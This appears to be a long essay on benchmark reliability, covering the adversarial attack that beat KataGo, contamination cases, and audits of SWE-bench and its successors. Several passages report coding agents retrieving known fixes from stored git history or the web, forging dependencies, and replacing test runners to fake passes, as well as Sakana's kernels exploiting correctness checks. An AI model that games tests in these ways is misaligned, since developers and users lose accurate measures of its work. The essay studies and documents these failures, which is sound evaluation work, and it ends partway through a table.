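The blog post *train test split* (2025) disputes the claim that performance on new data is "not predictable from benchmarking". It argues that a score can be an excellent guide to that performance if the test resembles the conditions of use closely enough.

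### A faithful copy keeps the cue

None of these retests would have caught the copyright tag on the PASCAL horses. If the organisers had repeated the same Flickr searches for the same period, the horse-themed site would probably have supplied tagged pictures again. A classifier that relied on the tag would have done as well as before, and the benchmark would have appeared to pass.

A careful retest recreates the pool that the old test came from. Recht and colleagues matched the source, the dates and the search words. Zhang and colleagues showed their writers the old problems and were pleased when people could hardly tell old from new. A closer copy measures memorisation and overfitting from repeated use more reliably, but it also reproduces more faithfully any cue that came from how the old test was built.

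SNLI's successor MultiNLI inherited its cue in this way, because its makers again asked people to write the hypotheses to order.

A low rate of failure in fresh tests therefore means that few winners owed their place to the particular items in the old test. Unintended cues could still be common, because a fresh test built the same way as the old one can contain the same cues. Finding them requires a different kind of test, and the most demanding kind has an opponent who tries to make the system fail.

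### The program that lost to a bad player

Go is a board game in which players place stones to claim territory, and capture enemy stones by surrounding them completely. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in 2016, and beat Ke Jie 3–0 in 2017. These matches served as benchmarks, though not in the strict sense, because they were public tests with a clear score that people cited as proof of ability.

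KataGo, released in 2019, is a free Go program that learned in a similar way to AlphaGo's successors and is stronger than any human player. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. The program then searches ahead, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move.

In work first published in November 2022, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program for the sole purpose of beating KataGo:

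1. They froze a copy of KataGo, so that it could not learn from its defeats.
2. They started the attacker as a random network and had it play an early, weak version of KataGo.
3. The attacker learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it consulted KataGo's network to predict the replies, instead of assuming that its opponent thought as it did.
4. Whenever the attacker won often enough, they gave it a stronger version of KataGo, and later one that searched further.

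The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power KataGo had used. It won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, when computer Go's scoring rules favoured the attacker. This was a rather technical victory, so the team blocked the trick and started again.

Training the second attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, where KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, which would take over an hour per move on good home hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

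The attacker was weak enough at Go that amateurs could beat it. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. A person can easily see this coming and prevent it. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90% of the games played online against a highly ranked KataGo bot that other people ran. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine free stones, a head start that should let a professional beat anybody. Other players used the ring to defeat several other leading programs.

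### Why self-play had not exposed the ring

KataGo trains by playing against itself and adjusting towards the moves that win. This ought to expose weaknesses, since an opponent that improves along with the program should punish every mistake. Idealised versions of self-play provably end in a strategy that nobody can exploit.

In practice, a program that trains by self-play faces an opponent with the same weaknesses. If KataGo misjudges a ring of stones as safe, its copy does too and is unlikely to attack it. The mistake goes unpunished, so training does little to correct it. Self-play resembles a test set drawn from the same pool as the training set, because each check shares the flaws of what it checks.

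Ordinary use didn't expose the fault either. Professionals and enthusiasts had played KataGo and studied its advice for three years, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the ring before. Someone trying to play well is unlikely to find such a strange plan.

Public claims sometimes go further than the evidence. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (August 2026), a Chinese news report, described Ke Jie telling a livestream audience that people can now beat the top programs by playing dumb, and that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo in 2017 if he had known the trick. He may be right, since the weakness affects many programs of that type, but these experiments used later programs, not the AlphaGo he played.

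KataGo's ordinary strength is not in doubt. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a match against it by two games to one, as 강 (2026) reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. But he started with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. The account of the second game in 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) describes him carefully protecting that lead, with no mention of a ring. The best player in the world needed two extra stones to win by playing well, while Pelrine could give away nine and win by exploiting the flaw. (The versions and settings differed, so the comparison is only rough.)

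### Three defences

KataGo learned to defend against the original ring attack but remained vulnerable to a variation of it. From December 2022, its developer, David Wu, started a small share of its training games from positions in which the attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a version that searched only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits by using a slightly different ring.

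In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) retested Wu's defence after more training and tested two of their own. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced the convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. Wu had suggested that KataGo might have learned a local rule for judging whether stones are safe, and that this rule fails on large groups.

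| Defended program | Visits per move | Games won by a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four attackers used some kind of ring. The rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them, but people found them all about equally easy to handle. Because the transformer failed too, the convolutional design is probably not the cause, and Tseng and colleagues now mainly suspect self-play. They also found a different weakness, in which KataGo pointlessly gives away two stones. An attacker that exploited it won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits.

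The defences did help. *Beyond the Board*, an online account of the work by FAR.AI, the non-profit institute behind it, reports that the attacker in the first row won only 27% of its games when KataGo had 65,536 visits. Another attacker, trained from an early starting point against the nine-round program, won 81% at 512 visits but 4% at 4,096. Attacks required more resources and became less reliable, but the team always found one that worked at some superhuman setting.

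### What each retest can certify

A good score on a fresh test set is sound evidence that the system's earlier result did not come merely from memorising the old items or from its builders tuning it to them. If the competing systems had similar training, their ranking is probably sound too. But a good score is not evidence that the system uses the intended ability, because the new items may contain the same unintended cues as the old ones. Items from a different source, such as another hospital, can expose reliance on some of those cues, but a lower score may only mean that these items are harder.

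Adversarial search is the deliberate hunt for inputs that make a system fail. One attack that works reliably proves that the system has a weakness, however many ordinary tests it has passed, but it doesn't show how often that weakness would matter to someone who isn't looking for it. A Go student can still learn a great deal from KataGo, for example, but anyone who bets money on its games has reason to worry.

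Failing to find a flaw is strong evidence of robustness only if the search was thorough. KataGo's record against the original attacker suggested that its flaw had been fixed, until the attacker was allowed to adapt. Tseng and colleagues therefore treat the computing power needed to find a winning attack as one measure of a system's robustness. The attacker that won 81% of its games against the nine-round program needed less than 5% of the computing power spent on training that program.

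## Answers left inside the test: coding benchmarks from 2023 to 2026

SWE-bench, the best-known test of whether AI systems can repair real software, consists of bugs that programmers have already fixed. In 2025, some coding agents bypassed the intended task because they could sometimes find the original fix inside the test environment. Nobody had trained them to attack the test, whereas researchers had trained the program that defeated KataGo specifically to beat it.

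SWE-bench and its successor also had many faults that lowered scores by rejecting correct repairs, so different faults could raise and lower the same score.

### From bug report to score

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, drew on 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers publish and discuss their code. They started with about 90,000 proposed changes and kept 2,294 that had resolved a reported problem and came with suitable tests. Each one became a task, which works like this:

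1. The system receives the problem report, which averages 195 words, and the project as it stood just before the fix, which averages 438,000 lines of code.
2. It writes a patch, a list of lines to remove and add.
3. The benchmark's software applies the patch and runs tests that the system has not seen. At least one of these tests failed before the original fix and passed after it. The others check that the patch has not broken anything that used to work.
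4. The system solves the task only if every test passes.

The score is the share of tasks solved, and the first scores were low. Anthropic's model Claude 2 solved 1.96% of the tasks when a simple search program chose which files to show it, and 4.8% when the team showed it exactly the files that the original fix had changed. These models read what they were given and wrote a patch, but could not run commands or look around a project.

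Jimenez and colleagues considered whether a model might cheat by reproducing later versions of a project that it had seen in training. They compared tasks from before 2023 with newer ones, found little difference for most models (Claude 2 solved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones), and concluded that models were unlikely to cheat in this way. But the models solved so few tasks that the comparison could hardly have detected such cheating, and much more capable models were still to come.

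### Five hundred checked tasks

OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench to track how well its models could work on their own, but found that some tasks were nearly impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a warning message whose exact wording the task description never gave. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the smaller, cleaner version that the company and SWE-bench's makers released in August 2024.

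The company recruited 93 software developers, who reviewed 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, three developers to a task. They rated how vague each report was and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. A serious complaint from one reviewer was enough to drop a task. This removed 68.3% of the tasks and left about 540, from which the company chose 500. The best score for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rose from 16% to 33.2%. Some of that gain may have come from a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty.

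Other researchers found flaws that made scores too high. In 2024 one group compared the successful patches of the leading system, SWE-agent running GPT-4, with the original fixes. For about a third of these patches, the issue report or the comments below it already contained the solution. In 2025 another group wrote extra tests and found 345 incorrect patches that had passed the original tests. Removing these false passes affected 24.4% of the entries on the Verified leaderboard and changed 11 rankings.

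Even a patch that does what the tests require may be one that a project's maintainers would refuse. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR had maintainers review patches by five AI models that had passed the automatic tests, along with the original human fixes for comparison. The title gives the result. ("PRs" are pull requests, the usual way to propose a change on GitHub.)

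The 2024 reviewers concentrated on the reports and the tests. They did not look for answers in the computer environment where agents would work.

### A loophole that waited for better agents

An agent is a model that can take many steps by itself, such as reading files, running commands and trying out changes. On SWE-bench, it works in a container, a sealed-off computer environment with the project already installed. Programmers record changes to a project with a program called Git, and a copy of the project usually includes its whole history. SWE-bench's setup software downloaded a project with its full history, then restored the files to their state just before the fix. But records of later changes, including the fix itself, could remain in storage.

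This is a dormant flaw, a loophole that exists in a benchmark from the start but that systems exploit only once they are capable enough. The models of 2023 could not run commands, so they could not have searched a project's history. Later agents could, but for some time they apparently did not.

In July 2025 an engineer at Epoch AI, a research institute that tests models, published a post about shrinking SWE-bench's containers. The project's history accounted for most of the space that could be saved in a typical container, and the engineer asked in passing whether it should be there. The engineer thought it was fair to include records from before the fix, since a human developer would have them too, but a "sophisticated cheating model" might be able to access later records. The engineer considered this "unlikely to be a problem currently", though it could become one with future models.

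In September 2025 Jacob Kahn, a researcher at Meta, reported on SWE-bench's public page that agents had already searched the code's later history and found the fixes. The evidence was in the transcripts, which record everything an agent read, wrote and ran during a test. In one, a model working on the testing tool pytest noted that later versions had fixed the bug and decided to apply the same fix. The examples included Claude 4 Sonnet, the model behind the top results when *What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) analysed two SWE-bench leaderboards.

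Members of the SWE-bench team said in an online discussion that they had written code to remove the later history and had wrongly believed this was enough. They said they had also read many transcripts, but only recent models used the loophole, perhaps because training had rewarded similar behaviour. They were already replacing the containers.

One of them wrote that the problem had affected a "tiny fraction" of agents in a "tiny fraction" of their runs, citing a linked comment. Another participant objected that the comment described only "a quick preliminary search" and that, according to it, the team had no automatic way to check existing transcripts. The estimate could have been right, but nobody had measured how many agents or runs were affected.

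The team's suggestion about training is plausible, because the environments in which developers train coding agents can have the same flaw, and an agent rewarded for finding the answer in training may well look for it in a test. *Avalon-M1*, a November 2026 paper on training a model, lists many such leaks. Two collections of training tasks included each project's full history, which contained the fix. In another, the agent could undo the change that had inserted the bug. In all, 60 environments returned some form of the reference answer to the model. When one route was closed, the agent often turned to another. In one collection, 11 of the 19 full rewards came from fetching material over the network.

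### Twenty-six tasks

The fix to the official containers left existing copies unchanged. IQuestLab released *IQuest-Coder-V1*, a family of open coding models, on 1 January 2026 and reported a score of 81.4% on Verified for the 40-billion-parameter version. That put a fairly small model ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (77.2%) and GPT-5.1 (76.3%), and some readers doubted the result.

IQuestLab had published the transcripts, so within days outsiders could see the agent looking up later fixes. The developers had run the test with the history still in place, about four months after Kahn's report. The corrected score was 76.2%, just below both rivals and 26 tasks lower than the original score on the 500-task test. One reader thought the developers had made an honest mistake, because anyone planning to cheat would be unlikely to publish the transcripts.

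Independent testers can avoid the problem by preparing their own environments. Epoch AI removes the later history and blocks network access for the results in its *SWE-bench Verified*.

### Answers in the model's memory

A model that memorized a fix during training can reproduce it without working it out. SWE-bench's bugs, discussions and fixes had been public for years, and OpenAI warned when it launched Verified that models had likely been trained on them.

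Researchers tested for this contamination much as others had tested SNLI, by withholding information that the task should require. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave models only the problem report and asked which file needed repair. The models named the right file up to 76% of the time without seeing the project. *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (2025) found models six times better at naming the edited files for Verified tasks than for tasks from other collections. Some of this success may be legitimate, since a report can mention the faulty component, and an experienced Django programmer could often guess the file too without having seen the particular task.

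More direct evidence came in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026). The company first became suspicious when its own model, GPT-5.2, solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a new setting called "edit_only", although the task description did not clearly ask for one. The model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of Django had introduced this setting.

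OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every Verified task. GPT-5 was given the task and the answer, and had up to 15 turns, adjusting its approach along the way, to draw out details that the other model could have learned only in training. Another model rated the responses, and a further check on the strongest cases confirmed that GPT-5 had not given too much away. All three models reproduced some fixes or task descriptions from memory. Gemini, given only a task's identification number, reproduced the description and the complete fix. Claude named the file and the function and quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

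These examples prove that all three models had seen some of the answers, but not how many, because OpenAI published examples rather than totals. A model that can recite a fix might also have been able to work it out without having seen it.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to measure the effect on scores by disguising the projects. Their software reworded the reports, renamed files and functions, reordered the code, and rewrote some of it without changing what it did. Django's "QuerySet", for instance, might become "LedgerSuite". The bugs and tests stayed the same.

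| Model | Original tasks | Disguised tasks | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | −6.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | −8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | −11.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | −14.4 |

The Gemini row isn't comparable with the others, because it covers only the 300 tasks that had shown the strongest signs of contamination. For the other three models, renaming alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the report lowered them by at most two points.

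The disguise might have made the tasks harder. To check, the team used 110 newer tasks from *SWE-rebench* (2025), which keeps collecting fresh bugs so that models cannot have trained on them. GPT-5.4-mini solved 19 of these (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. If its score had dropped by the same proportion as on Verified, it would have solved only four or five fewer, so the unchanged score is some evidence that the disguise did not make the tasks harder, but it is not decisive.

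Renaming also takes away knowledge that a good programmer is supposed to have. In one Django task, the agent went straight to the relevant files and finished in 37 steps. With everything renamed, it needed 217 steps to reach the same patch. A person who knew Django well would also slow down if somebody renamed all its parts. The drops therefore combine the loss of memorised answers with the loss of ordinary familiarity, and the experiment can't separate the two.

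Press (2026), one of SWE-bench's makers, rejects the claim that public data makes such benchmarks invalid, because scores started near zero although the answers were already online. This suggests that models don't just memorise them. It is a fair reply to the claim that contamination explains everything, but early models had trouble even producing a usable patch, so a model could have remembered something about a fix and still scored close to zero. In the search-based test of 2023, fewer than a third of Claude 2's patches could be applied to the project.

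### Correct repairs that failed

OpenAI originally started its February audit to find out whether the remaining failures on Verified were caused by the models' limitations or by flaws in the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

Its staff selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every problem they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138:

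- **Narrow tests (35.5%)** required a particular way of doing the job. In one task, the tests looked for a function named "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the report. A correct repair that used any other name failed.
- **Wide tests (18.8%)** checked for extra work that the report had not requested. One original fix had dealt with three bugs at once, and the tests covered all three, but the task described only one.
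- **Other faults** accounted for the remaining 5.1%.

The 59.4% is the share of the 138 audited tasks that were faulty, not of all 500 in the benchmark. OpenAI chose tasks on which a strong model had failed, where faults of this kind should be most common. The 82 faulty tasks are 16% of the benchmark, and the audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks. An earlier review by Epoch AI had judged Verified's error rate relatively low.

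These 82 tasks had all passed a 2024 review by three developers, in which one serious complaint was enough to remove a task. Dan, Da and colleagues, in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (October 2026), a paper on repairing Verified's successor, explain that reviews can miss faults that become visible only when a capable agent writes a reasonable solution and the tests reject it. Flaws that lower scores can therefore also go unnoticed at first. A failure was unremarkable when the best systems solved a third of the tasks, but once they solved four-fifths, the impossible tasks made up a large share of what was left.

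The two kinds of flaw also reinforce each other, because tests that are unfair to an honest solver favor a model that has memorized the answers. If the 82 faulty tasks were impossible without inside information, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. A model that had memorized the original fixes could score higher, because it could reproduce details such as the function name "get_annotation". OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark in training. It stopped reporting Verified results and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

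### The successor had the same loophole

SWE-bench Pro, from Scale AI, has 731 public tasks from 11 projects in several programming languages. Its fixes tend to be longer than those in Verified, and people wrote additional instructions for each task. But like Verified, it consists of bugs that programmers had already fixed in public. According to Dan and colleagues, users reported in 2025 and again in 2026 that its containers included the projects' later history.

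The most detailed measurement came from Cursor, a company that sells an AI coding tool. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that Cursor had an AI agent read all 731 transcripts from a run by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. The agent saw each task and transcript, but not whether the patch had passed, and judged whether the model had worked out the fix or retrieved it. It classed 63% of the successful solutions as retrieved. In 57% of the transcripts the model had found the fix on the public web, and in 9% it had searched the project's stored history.

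Sometimes the test environment revealed that a fix already existed. In a task from SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark, an agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in a program called jq. The container had a newer copy of jq in which the bug no longer occurred, so the agent inferred that somebody had already fixed it and went looking for the fix.

An AI auditor can misclassify a transcript, so Cursor also reran the test under stricter conditions. It removed the history and blocked the network, except for downloads of software the projects needed. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point, which somewhat supports the SWE-bench team's view that the loophole had mattered little for earlier models.

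The 63% and the fall of 14 points measure different things. If Opus retrieved 63% of its successes, retrieved fixes account for about 55% of all tasks (0.63 × 87.1) and its own work for about 32%. Yet it solved 73% when retrieval was blocked. Assuming that it could repeat the 32%, it must have worked out about three-quarters of the fixes it had previously looked up:

(73.0 − 32.2) / 54.9 ≈ 0.74.

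So the model usually copied an answer it could have found by itself. Dan and colleagues report a similar result from another run, in which a leading model copied fixes from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. It still solved 237 of these, about two-thirds, when GitHub was blocked.

Blocking the network may also have removed legitimate help, such as documentation, so cheating may not account for the whole drop. According to Jain, agents tried to retrieve answers more often when told to keep working without stopping.

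The loophole changed rankings as well as scores. Among the 18 combinations of model and effort setting in Cursor's results for SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 fell from ninth under normal conditions to last under strict ones, while Opus 4.6 at its highest setting rose from fifteenth to eighth. Scores generally fell less for OpenAI's GPT models than for the newest Claude models. Hardt's argument for trusting the rankings depends on a flaw helping all competitors about equally, but this loophole helped some models much more than others.

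Two other projects had the same problem. Datacurve, a start-up that sells coding data to AI companies, made DeepSWE, a benchmark with much longer repairs, averaging 668 changed lines. According to Mentat's *The benchmark that caught itself*, Datacurve found from the transcripts that Claude Opus had been reading fixes from the stored history. It then had to retract some of its own scores, because its testers had leaked answers to a model in the same way.

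The second project, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, blocked code-hosting sites, hid material related to the tests and revised 102 tasks. Dan and colleagues, who made a competing repair, cite its finding that with the leaks closed, 186 of one model's passes became failures, while only 15 failures became passes. If the run covered all 731 tasks, the model's pass rate fell by 23 percentage points.

### A recommendation withdrawn after five months

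In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark it had recommended in February. On Pro's public tasks, the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a review in two stages. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts at all 731 tasks, and flagged 286 as suspicious. Two separate groups then examined those 286:

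- AI agents with access to each project ran tests and studied the failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
- Experienced engineers, five to a task, formed their own opinion before seeing the filter's analysis. They judged 249 broken, or 34.1%.

OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. Neither group looked at the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true figure could be higher.

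Again, some faults made tasks unfairly hard and others made them too easy to pass. Some tests were too strict, and some instructions were misleading or left out requirements. Other tests checked too little and let incomplete repairs pass. The engineers considered such weak tests the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents considered them the main fault in 4.1%.

The audit's figures suggest that models had been passing broken tasks. If all 249 tasks the engineers rejected had been impossible, no model could have scored above 65.9%, but the best had reached 80.3%. Lenient tests can account for up to 9.4 of the extra 14.4 points. The other five or more must come from tasks whose tests or instructions were unfair to an honest solver. Models may have guessed the missing requirements in some of these tasks, and copied or remembered the original fix in others. The original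 fix passes even an unfair test because the test was written to fit it.

### Repairing the test and closing the exits

Dan and colleagues, from Scale AI and Reflection AI, then went through the entire public set. AI agents looked for faults, and 23 software engineers spent 404 hours checking the agents' findings. If the instructions were at fault, the engineers rewrote them. Another engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the fix, then had to solve the task from the new text alone. If the tests were at fault, the team normally removed the task instead of adjusting the tests. They repaired 391 tasks and removed 89, leaving 642.

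| Main fault | Tasks repaired or removed | Usual effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| The grading software or environment decides the result | 247 | Too low |
| The tests require something the instructions do not mention | 141 | Too low |
| The instructions contradict the tests | 15 | Too low |
| The tests miss part of the job | 34 | Too high |
| The instructions give away the solution | 22 | Too high |
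| Other | 21 | Unclear |

Faults that lower scores outnumber those that raise them by 403 to 56. The first row needs some caution because most of those repairs narrowed the grading to the relevant tests, and the table counts tasks that the team changed, not wrong grades that a system received. It also omits loopholes that affected every task, such as the stored history and the open network, which could raise scores a great deal.

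Some repairs made an obvious difference. In one task, an agent had to list the applications on a Mac. The tests required the name "Sample", but the instructions led agents to report "Sample.app", so every system tested failed. Once the instructions included removing the ending, all five systems passed.

The team also changed how the test runs. During the task, the agent can reach only the model that controls it. Afterwards, the grading software applies the agent's patch to a fresh copy of the project. Previously, it graded the work in the container the agent had just used. Dan and colleagues showed that this was unsafe with a simple script that passed without repairing anything, by replacing the program that runs the tests with one that reported success.

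Real agents used subtler versions of this trick. When they couldn't download software that a project needed, some built a fake version outside the patch. Gemini 3.8 Flash did this in three tasks, and Claude Opus 5 and a model called Inkling also produced forgeries. All of these solutions passed in the agent's own container and failed in the fresh one. A fresh container can't catch a forgery inside the patch, so the team searches the patches for those separately.

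Under the new rules, Opus 5 solved all but four of the 642 tasks (99.4%), and the weakest of the 11 systems tested solved 87.2%. The leading agents can evidently do nearly all of this work without access to the answers during the test. The scores are not directly comparable with earlier ones, because the team had removed 89 tasks and clarified the instructions for many others. The fixes are also all older than the models, so the closed network does not stop a model from using any answers it learned in training.

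## How long discovery took, and who made it

Across the documented cases, the delay before discovery ranges from zero to about ten years. Outside readers caught IQuestLab's inflated score within days, although the loophole behind it had been in SWE-bench for almost two years before anyone reported an agent using it. Outsiders made three other quick discoveries, one by examining the model, another by examining its output and the third by examining its training data.

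### Reflection 70B: two days

On 5 September 2024 Matt Shumer, who ran the start-up HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B as "the world's top open-source model". It was a version of Meta's Llama 3.1, further trained to check its own answers before giving them. Its reported scores included 99.2% on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic.

Hugh Zhang, who had led the GSM1k study, doubted that figure the same day. In a post quoted by DailyAI, he noted that more than 1% of the answers in GSM8K's key are probably wrong. If so, a model that solved every problem correctly would score below 99%, and another model could score above 99% only by giving some of the same wrong answers as the key.

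On 7 September the testing firm Artificial Analysis posted its own evaluation of Reflection 70B, according to OODA Loop's *New open source AI leader Reflection 70B's performance questioned, accused of fraud*. Two days later VentureBeat, which had broken the story, added a note to its article *Meet the new most powerful open source AI model in the world* (2024), saying that outside testers had failed to reproduce the scores and that people were accusing Shumer of fraud.

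The explanation took another month. In VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post mortem report* (2024), Sahil Chaudhary, whose company had supplied the training data, blamed a bug in the evaluation code, which mishandled responses from an outside service. He corrected the GSM8K score to 95.2% and lowered the score on MATH, a harder mathematics test, from 79.7% to 70.8%. Two other scores fell by two or three points, and two rose slightly. The Decoder's *World's best open source model falls short of promised performance* (2024) quotes Shumer, who conceded that the model "didn't achieve the benchmarks originally reported".

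One sceptic doubted that the bug was the whole story, pointing out that a month was long enough to train a different model and present it as the original. Either way, Reflection's published scores were wrong, whereas the Fisher vector classifier really did score 80.45, partly by relying on the tag in the PASCAL horse images. Anyone who could run Reflection and the test could discover the error without examining how the model reached its answers.

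### The AI CUDA Engineer: four days at most

On 20 February 2025 the Japanese start-up Sakana AI announced a system that writes CUDA kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on NVIDIA's chips. The company said its kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch, the usual machine-learning software (Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*). The system was tested on KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks. Each task is to rewrite a piece of PyTorch code as a kernel that produces the same output in less time.

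*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes an evolutionary search. In every round, a group of language models proposed four new kernels. Software compared each kernel's output with PyTorch's and timed the ones that matched. Before the next round, the models received up to five of the successful kernels, sorted from slowest to fastest. This kind of search easily spreads a trick, because a kernel that fools the check appears both correct and extremely fast, so the models receive it as the best example to follow.

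Sakana had released thousands of the kernels, and the Twitter user @main_horse tested some of them. The paper credits this user with helping to identify a "memory exploit" that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. *KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes a loophole of this type. The kernel does nothing, but the checking software looks for its output in memory that still holds PyTorch's correct answer, so the kernel passes.

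The company had seen a similar problem before the launch, when it threw out some results because kernels were reusing the output of an earlier PyTorch run. It blocked that exploit but missed another. According to the paper, the exploit worked in "a small percentage of cases", but in the statement that Halfacree quoted on 24 February, the company admitted that the system could also find other exploits in the tasks themselves, promised revised results and apologised.

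Some of those weaknesses in the tasks were already public. METR had removed 43 tasks from its version of KernelBench, and Sakana mentioned METR's filtering in its paper but kept the full set for comparison. One type of faulty task required the mean of a softmax. A softmax turns *n* numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, so their mean is always 1/*n*, and a kernel can return that constant without calculating anything.

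In a later paper from the company, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a new version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times over PyTorch. Without the exploitable tasks, the average was 1.49 times.

KernelBench's makers now recommend a check that needs only the claimed running time and the chip's specifications. Multiplying two square matrices with *N* rows takes about 2*N*³ operations. For *N* = 4,096 that is 137 billion, and NVIDIA's H100 chip can do at most about 990 trillion a second with numbers of the relevant type. The job must therefore take at least

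137 × 10⁹ / (990 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.14 milliseconds.

If a kernel appears to finish sooner than the limit allows, either it has not done the work or the timer is wrong. The check catches only the most extreme claims, because a kernel can cheat and still stay within the limit.

### Soofi S: eleven days at most

On 13 July 2026 a German consortium released Soofi S, a language model with the best average scores in German and English among fully open models, according to the consortium's own report. "Fully open" means the developers publish the training data and code as well as the model. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) covered the launch and reported that Soofi S led an NVIDIA model with the same design by 9.6 points on the science test GPQA-Diamond.

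People outside the project soon read the training data and found reworded GPQA questions in it, in English and in machine-translated German. By 24 July the consortium had confirmed the contamination. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) traced it to how their software selected data. The team had meant to include reworded practice questions from 25 standard tests, and the software selected any data labelled "train". GPQA has no practice questions, but its makers published the whole test as a single file, which is labelled "train" by default. The same mistake let in three other tests, though the team had not reported scores on those.

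Nothing in the scores indicated a problem. The GPQA-Diamond score rose gradually from 32.3 to 43.4 during the later part of training. This 11.1-point gain looked ordinary because scores rose by 18.3 points on the coding test HumanEval and by 9.0 on the science test MMLU-STEM over the same period. Some of the GPQA-Diamond gain may have been genuine, but the disclosure gives no estimate of how much.

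The team removed GPQA from its results and recalculated the averages for all 16 models, which left the reported rankings unchanged. It now also checks each source against a list of approved data and searches the final mixture for runs of words that match a test. The list addresses the actual mistake, but the search would probably have missed many of these questions because they were reworded or translated.

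The Decoder reports that Nicolas Flores-Herr, one of the project's advisers, called the incident evidence that the open approach works, since outsiders could find the problem only because the data was public. The argument is sound, though it is also convenient for a developer who has just had to correct a report. When the data isn't public, outsiders have to question a model and see whether it recites an answer, as OpenAI had to do with Claude and Gemini.

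### Thirteen cases side by side

The table is ordered from the longest delay to the shortest. Where a flaw affected a whole type of system, the delay is measured from the introduction of the method or the benchmark, as marked.

| Result | Announced | Flaw shown | Delay | Who showed it | How | What they needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music classifiers on GTZAN | 2002 (benchmark) | 2012 | About 10 years | Specialist in music and signal processing | Identified the recordings | The dataset |
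| Fisher vector classifier on PASCAL horses | 2010 (method) | 2016 | About 6 years | Builders of an explanation tool | Attribution maps | Public pictures and software |
| KataGo | 2019 | November 2022 | About 3 years | Researchers studying attacks | Trained an opponent | The program and a lot of computing power |
| Systems on SNLI | August 2015 (benchmark) | Spring 2018 | 31 months | Three research groups, one including a maker of the test | Hid the premise | The dataset |
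| Coding agents on SWE-bench | October 2023 (benchmark) | September 2025 | 23 months | Researcher at Meta | Read transcripts | Published transcripts |
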